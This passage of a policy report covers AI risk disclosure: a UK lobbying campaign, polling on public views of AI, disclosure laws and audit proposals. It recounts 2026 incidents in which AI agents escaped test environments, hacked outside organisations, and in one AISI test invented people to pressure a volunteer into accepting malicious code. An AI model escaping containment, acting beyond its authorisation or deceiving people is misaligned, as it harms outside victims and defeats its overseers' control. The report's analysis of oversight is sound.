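| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown |
| Results UK (global poverty) | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs' signatures on a motion, and a new law | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

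The evaluators concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. It gained about 94 legislators a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, the campaign they considered most similar. But ControlAI's total includes the devolved legislatures and a larger share of peers. ControlAI and Zero Hour each gained about 35 MPs a year, while the People's Pledge gained 87. ControlAI's pace also looks slower if measured from September 2024, when García Martínez says the first briefings took place, instead of from December, when the evaluators start counting.

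The other campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. A poll had found 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero emissions target. According to the evaluators, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI's campaign. It is therefore impressive that ControlAI recruited MPs about as quickly as a campaign on a familiar subject.

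The evaluators disclosed a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on the draft. The evaluators chose the comparison campaigns, judged how demanding each request was, and recommended more funding for ControlAI.

### What a signature shows

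A signature shows that a legislator is willing to be publicly associated with the subject, but not how well they understand it. Nobody tested what legislators knew before and after a briefing, though they evidently learned something. García Martínez found that they were very surprised to hear that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer has programmed them to.

Someone could also sign the statement without fearing extinction, because its first sentence reports what other people have said about that risk. García Martínez writes that later conversations moved from regulation to prohibition. But the 125 legislators had signed a call for regulation, so ControlAI can't count them all as supporters of a ban.

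Some of the signatories have also acted in Parliament. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates, one of them on an international moratorium. On March 18 a cross-party group tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, which may be a better guide than the 125 signatures to how many legislators will act. The Commons had not considered it when the evaluators wrote in May.

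Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual members very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Big Ask helped produce a law, but it had at least three times as many people working on Parliament, and about 200,000 members of the public wrote to their MPs.

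### The industry's access to ministers

ControlAI mostly met backbenchers and peers, while the AI industry mostly met the government. Using official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 through the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. Ministers at the department responsible for technology held 314 of these meetings, or about five a week, and industry voices there outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Google and DeepMind together had 37 meetings at the department, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

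The evaluators accept that this is not a like-for-like comparison, since ControlAI was mainly trying to reach legislators. Ministers are also supposed to meet companies, and a meeting does not prove undue influence. The disclosures leave out special advisers and informal conversations, so the true number of contacts is higher.

Official records of ministerial meetings describe the subject briefly, if at all. Some executives may have warned ministers about their own unreleased models, and others may have asked for cheaper electricity. Outsiders, including most MPs, can't tell which. Ministers who hear mainly from companies will learn a lot about AI, but they may not learn what to ask about subjects the companies would rather avoid.

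### A government study that stayed private

A government that tests models itself depends less on what companies choose to reveal. But it also decides whether anyone else sees the results, and its reasons for keeping them private may have nothing to do with safety.

In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The participants found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards. They also found that some categories in NIST's framework for assessing AI risks were too vague to use.

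NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so this explanation rests on unnamed sources.

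Officials could have had a good reason to withhold the 139 methods, since some might have worked on other products. They could still have published how many there were, the kinds of failure and the problems with the framework. The companies had representatives at the exercise, so they could learn from it and fix their systems. Other agencies and companies that relied on the framework did not get the same warning. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan called for the same kind of testing.

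### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two companies and a government institute found that AI agents had attacked real targets during their tests. The timing of each disclosure shows how much officials could have learned and when.

Hugging Face noticed the first of these attacks itself. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) reports that OpenAI's models tried to escape a test environment around July 9 and attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on July 16. It also went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

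OpenAI found evidence of the escape on July 18 or 19. It confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and told the public on July 21. OpenAI may have known more about the attack than the people investigating it for up to three days. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity, but did not say when.

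OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26. The same day, the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period would not have covered the earlier warnings described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

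OpenAI took longer to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and filled it with messages. Its leaders knew for weeks before they said anything publicly, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). OpenAI also reported the incident privately to the European Commission, which confirmed this in early September but would not say when it had received the report.

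Anthropic began searching its records because of OpenAI's announcement, as it explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It started on July 23, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. A misconfigured test environment had left its Claude models connected to the internet, and they had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

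The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught an incident in its own tests sooner. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped the tests within about an hour. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs since July 25, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the models were not running as customers would use them. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

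AISI warned GitHub, where the agent had tried to plant the code, before publishing its account of the incident. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) gives the publication date as August 4. In October, AISI published a further study of why the models had behaved this way.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester found it | Who heard privately | When the tester told the public |
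|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 18 or 19 | Hugging Face, about July 21; the European Commission, before publication | July 21 |
| OpenAI's agents and the German wiki | Spring | Not disclosed | The Commission, on an undisclosed date | Weeks after its leaders knew |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 24 | Victims, July 27; the Commission, before publication | July 30 |
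| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Those affected, on an undisclosed date | After August 31 |
| AISI's tests | July 25–28 | July 28 | GitHub, before publication | August 4 |

Anthropic's longest delays came before anyone at the company knew about the incidents. It discovered the April incident after about three months and the January incident after about seven. Once it knew about the first three, it took six days to tell the public. A rule requiring companies to promptly tell the government what they know would not have led to the incidents being discovered any sooner. OpenAI's announcement led to their being discovered sooner because it gave Anthropic a reason to look.

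Officials could have privately asked every developer to search its records, but only if they had known there was something to look for. Other incidents may still be undiscovered. Jeffrey Ladish, head of Palisade Research, which studies AI's hacking abilities, suspects several top companies have had incidents they failed to detect or didn't disclose, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests*.

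Publishing quickly made Anthropic's first account of its three incidents less reliable. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs, and blamed its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. An official who read only the July report would have got a more reassuring explanation than Anthropic now accepts. This is a reason to label early findings as provisional, as Anthropic partly did, and to publish corrections. Waiting for the full study would have kept the incidents from other developers for at least another month.

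Even a prompt announcement may not reach the people who make laws. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns with ControlAI, said she couldn't believe how far down her news she had to scroll to find OpenAI's attack. She was following the subject closely, which most of her colleagues presumably were not.

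### The European Commission's questions

On July 31, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's July statement had not mentioned informing any government. The public therefore learned of these private reports from the officials who had received them.

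The Commission did not learn enough from the briefings. In August, its AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act. The office then judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a *Euronews* story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, made the requests public at a conference in Dublin in October.

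The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent two requests to each company and received the replies on November 24. Nearly four months after the private briefings, officials were still gathering basic facts. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August.

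The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts some research, and these models attacked outsiders during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during that research.

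American officials have less power to demand answers. Covino and colleagues note that no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or incidents, and they expect existing state laws to compel few answers in this case. Their memo therefore lists questions for Congress to ask, including how many times in the past year an internal AI system went beyond what its developer had authorised, and how many of those events the company disclosed to anyone.

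### Would officials hear less if everything were public?

A company that expects its report to become public has a reason to write as little as it can, or to decide that an incident was too minor to report. If the report is confidential, its engineers can describe a mistake before they fully understand it, with less fear of how investors, rivals and plaintiffs will respond. They can also include details that would help an attacker if published. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about their cryptography findings well before the public heard of them, and telling the public first would have been reckless.

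The German wiki gives some support to this argument. Hennis doubts that the incident counted as serious under the AI Act, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, but OpenAI filed a report anyway. It had signed the EU's code of practice, which assures companies that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this assurance makes it easier to report a doubtful case. But OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more, so it might have filed the report without it.

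Covino and colleagues complain that policymakers depend on voluntary disclosure, and they recommend more secure channels for companies to share information with the government. These positions are compatible because officials can require a report and still keep parts of it confidential.

Publicity may discourage a company from reporting its own incidents, but it can also lead other companies to find theirs. Suppose a developer would report 15 incidents a year in confidence but only five if the reports were public. If those five public reports led four rivals to search their records, and each found and reported three incidents, officials would learn of 17 in total, compared with 15 under confidentiality. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either effect. The events of July 2026 suggest that the second effect can be large, at least when the first report is alarming enough.

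Confidential reports also have to reach officials who can use them. The Commission could reject the companies' first documents as inadequate because it had staff to assess them and the power to demand more. An agency without that power may have to accept whatever a company offers, and may hesitate to complain for fear that the company will stop sharing information. If the agency's leaders also dislike the information they receive, as they reportedly did with the 2024 study, legislators may never know to ask about it.

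## How does the public respond to warnings about AI?

People who want to tell the public less about AI risk usually fear a bad reaction. People might panic, or give up because disaster seems certain. Talk of extinction might distract them from harms that AI already causes, or convince investors that the technology must be extremely valuable. It might also make AI a partisan issue. Researchers have tested the fear about distraction most carefully.

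### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The critics had in mind problems such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential threats. A second group read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

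The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many tests they ran.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
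| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by about 7% of the scale. The best evidence that these headlines distract people from present harms is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not appear in the larger third study. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

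Participants answered immediately after reading, so the experiments can't show what years of alarming coverage would do. Grants, newspaper space and officials' time are also scarce in a way that worry isn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction warnings could still affect what institutions fund and regulate, even if they don't make individuals less concerned about bias.

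### Which messages change minds?

A longer presentation can have a larger effect than a few headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if developers build advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Those who already knew the subject well changed their views least. The survey had no control group, and people who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical of the public. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants people to take the danger seriously, co-wrote the study.

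*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily picture themselves in the story. Citing message tests on 1,063 people, the paper reports that concern rises more when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI, so they have practical experience but also a stake in the findings.

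Someone whose main fear is extinction would find this advice awkward to follow. A campaigner who talks only about jobs because jobs test better is doing what Leahy and Alfour complained of, and listeners may feel misled when they find out. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" and still recruited legislators, though it could explain itself to them in meetings.

### Panic

Disaster researchers define panic as fleeing or fighting out of fear with no regard for others, and they rarely find it. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke summarised five decades of research on floods, earthquakes and other disasters, which showed that most people stay calm and help those around them, including strangers. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher found the same pattern in accounts by survivors of the 2005 London bombings, who described much more helping than selfishness.

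Officials often expect panic and disorder. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue work and deal with looters instead. Many of the reports of violence turned out to be false or exaggerated. Clarke and Chess (2008) used the term "elite panic" for fearful reactions among the people in charge. There is no good figure for how often officials wrongly expect panic, partly because those who keep quiet to prevent it seldom write down their reason.

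People can overreact without panicking. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles, a few thousand people, to leave. About 144,000 people left, mostly calmly, after days of contradictory statements from the company and the authorities. This supports giving the public clearer information at least as much as it supports giving them less.

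People cannot flee from AI when they are warned about it, so the more likely danger is panic selling, as happened with Bitcoin after the cryptography warnings in December. The wider public has been steadier. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed from March, even though AI agents had since hacked several organisations and the heads of the leading developers had called for a slowdown.

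### How worried are Americans?

Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in each. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel.

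The size of the gap depends on whether people can choose a middle answer. Four of the surveys, all from 2026, show this:

| Survey | Negative about AI | Positive | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 42% | 17% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
| Ipsos, October | 57% | 42% | Not offered |

Wording matters even more for questions about extinction. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A month later, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Quinnipiac figure includes people who are only somewhat concerned about a possibility, so the lower figure, still a third of the country, is a better guide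 to how many people think the danger is large.

Americans agree more about what to do. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% think AI is developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of AI, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

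### Fatalism

In one poll, few voters who expected AI to cause human extinction treated it as a top issue, which looks like evidence that warnings make people fatalistic, but other voters were about as unlikely to do so. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% expected extinction without ranking AI that highly, only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else.

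These voters may have given up, may have thought extinction was a long way off, or may have only half believed the answer they gave the pollster. Rent and medical bills are also more pressing.

The Annenberg survey offers some evidence against fatalism. Among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said that the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. People who thought disaster was unavoidable would have little reason to want more rules, though telling a pollster that the government should act takes little effort.

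Someone can want regulation and still feel personally helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who worries about losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

An experiment could settle whether a warning makes people more or less willing to act. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only the results on distraction.

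### Party politics

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but this has reversed. In 2022, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). By June 2026, the figures were 49% and 56%. Since 2023, concern has risen 18 points among liberal Democrats and fallen 14 points among conservative Republicans.

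The timing suggests that extinction warnings did not cause the partisan divide. Concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT spread and company leaders signed the extinction statement. The parties diverged only afterwards. As they did, the share of Democrats who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans hardly changed. Politicians' positions and arguments over data centres may explain much of the shift.

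Voters on the left and right disagree more about whether to pause AI development than about how dangerous AI is. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a September Politico survey of 2,064 adults, grouped by how they voted in 2024. In both groups, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% on the left wanted to pause development, compared with 44% on the right.

This agreement about the danger may not last. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Supporters tend to adopt their party leader's position, whatever the original warning said. Advocates can try to limit this partisan divide by recruiting speakers from both sides. In September, Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon headlined a Washington event on controlling AI, according to Common Dreams'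 *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

### What do people know?

Most surveys ask people how much they think they know about AI, and very few test what they actually know. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45% said they knew a great deal or a good amount in March 2026, slightly fewer than the 47% a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. So people are hearing much more about AI but don't feel much better informed.

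In December 2022, Pew tested about 11,000 adults on whether they could identify the use of AI in six everyday settings, such as email and online shopping. Only 30% got all six right. The test didn't measure whether people understand frontier models. A useful survey today would include questions on whether developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, whether anyone outside a company must approve a model before staff use it, and whether engineers can read a model's goals from its code.

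Without such surveys, nobody can tell whether the warnings have informed the public or only alarmed it. Someone can support safety standards in general out of concern alone, but they need some knowledge of AI to judge whether a six-week delay to a training run is a serious measure. García Martínez found gaps in basic knowledge even among legislators.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies gain from frightening people, because a product that could end civilisation sounds powerful and a company that warns of this looks important and responsible. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, for example, have dismissed such warnings as "end-of-humanity hype".

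To show that warnings attract money, someone would have to separate their effect from that of the technology itself. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both impressed investors and made people worry about where AI was heading. Amodei's call for a slowdown evidently didn't scare investors away from Anthropic's stock market flotation two months later, but they could also see that the business was growing fast, so the flotation doesn't show whether warnings attract money.

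The critics have a stronger point about vagueness. Amodei has said there is a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Nobody can check that number, and a company can repeat it for years without changing anything. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's detailed account of what agents had done without permission in its tests gave other researchers something to examine, and it made the institute look careless. A warning is also more believable if the speaker gives something up because of it. Most of the public is unconvinced so far. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

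### The lawsuit of November 2026

Warnings can now be used in court against the people who give them. On November 12, four non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They argue that the companies are breaking California's law on unfair business practices by, among other things, creating a public nuisance. They want the court to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

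The complaint relies partly on the defendants' own statements. It cites remarks by Amodei and Musk about AI destroying civilisation, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. It also cites an Anthropic stock-market filing which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

This complaint gives company lawyers an obvious reason to tell executives to stop giving odds of disaster. If executives comply, the public will lose some empty phrases but also some sincere estimates, which staff and officials most need to hear before they can act together. The suit also makes the theory that these warnings are marketing a little less plausible, because few companies would advertise with statements that a plaintiff can use to ask a judge to shut down their research.

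The deterrent has limits, however. The non-profits also rely on incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which would be on the record even if no executive had mentioned extinction. Meta is a defendant even though news accounts of the complaint quote nobody from the company. Companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks or face a different kind of lawsuit. Litigation can also bring out new information. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In response, a company spokesperson revealed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models.

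## Which arrangements lie between secrecy and full disclosure?

Some governments now tell frontier developers in advance what to publish and what to send to officials in confidence. The effectiveness of these rules depends on whether anyone outside the company can check what it discloses. Lawsuits can also bring out information, but usually as a side effect and after something has gone wrong.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU

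The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, protect their model weights and respond to incidents. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

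"Catastrophic risk" here covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Legislators amended it to match California's law more closely and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers can already register through a state website.

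In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the riskiest models can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The Act still binds companies that don't sign.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Safety framework, and a risk summary for each released model | The same | Summary of training data. Under the code, also summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where these help others to assess or reduce the risk |
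| What officials see in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and incident reports | The same | Fuller frameworks and model reports, technical documents on request, and incident reports |
| What developers may redact from public documents | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
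| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who can check | The attorney general can sue | A new state office, and the attorney general | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
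| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No | Yes, and enforceable since August 2026 |

The two state laws sensibly require a developer that removes something from a published document to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. This comes close to Dennis Thompson's idea of being open about the existence of a secret. But neither law requires an official to compare the two versions, so readers have to trust the developer's reasons unless someone opens an investigation.

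Both laws also require less public disclosure about internal models than about released ones. The duty to publish a risk summary begins when a developer makes a model available for others to use, and giving outside evaluators access doesn't count. A developer that keeps its strongest model in-house can therefore tell the public less about it than about a weaker one it sells. This matters more now that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models.

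Officials get the quarterly summaries of internal risks, but their ability to share them may be limited. California's law expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but this permission doesn't mention the summaries. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the new state office share both summaries and incident reports with other parts of government.

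The definition of a reportable incident leaves an even larger gap. In both states, an incident normally counts only if someone died or was injured, or if a catastrophic risk materialized. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, provided this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Most of the agent break-ins of 2026 probably did not qualify, since they injured nobody. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold for this reason.

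Anthropic found its first three incidents by July 24. If the break-ins had counted as reportable, New York would have required a report by about July 27 and California by August 8. The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The fines differ even more. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

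### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 covers some of the same ground without creating any legal duties. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack other systems.
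2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The auditors' findings go to the company's own directors. The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* says the four layers will give the public confidence, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. A customer who knows only that an auditor visited can't tell whether the findings were good or terrible.

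According to Business Standard, the accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company can choose its own. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The developers must publish redacted summaries and give the full reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The companies could do something similar now by publishing a summary of the audits they have already promised under the accord.

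### How an audit can protect a secret

Investors rely on financial auditors, who read a company's private records and publish an opinion on its accounts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose similar audits for AI safety. An auditor would check a developer's claims against confidential evidence, publish its conclusions with sensitive details removed, and give the full report to the board and sometimes to a regulator. Brundage and his co-authors think transparency alone can't create justified trust, because many important details should stay confidential and only experts can interpret them.

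Suppose a developer claims that human experts review every change its AI agents make to the training process. Publishing the changes would reveal its methods, but an auditor could compare the full list of changes with the review records, interview the reviewers, and publish only whether the claim was true.

An audit works only if the auditor can see enough. For Brundage and colleagues, that includes the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors should also look beyond released products, because a model can do harm while only employees are using it.

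Auditors need complete records and software to search them, because a small sample would probably miss rare incidents. Anthropic's search of its own records initially found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. An auditor who read 200 of those runs at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing any of the three. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 89,000 runs.

Auditors need to be able to decide what to examine. OpenAI, for example, limited METR and Redwood Research's study of the Hugging Face attack to one week. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen an investigation as problems emerge and to choose their own measures of safety.

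A January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which is roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought the third and fourth were not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An audit today can therefore catch mistakes and careless claims, but a determined company might still deceive the auditors.

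Auditors can have bad incentives too, because a company that pays for its own audit can choose a firm likely to approve its work. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, though this doesn't undermine their argument about access.

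California passed two laws in September 2026 to set standards for AI auditors and create a public register of them. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Audits also go out of date quickly because a developer can change a model within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold and withdraw the conclusions when those conditions change.

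### Whistleblowers

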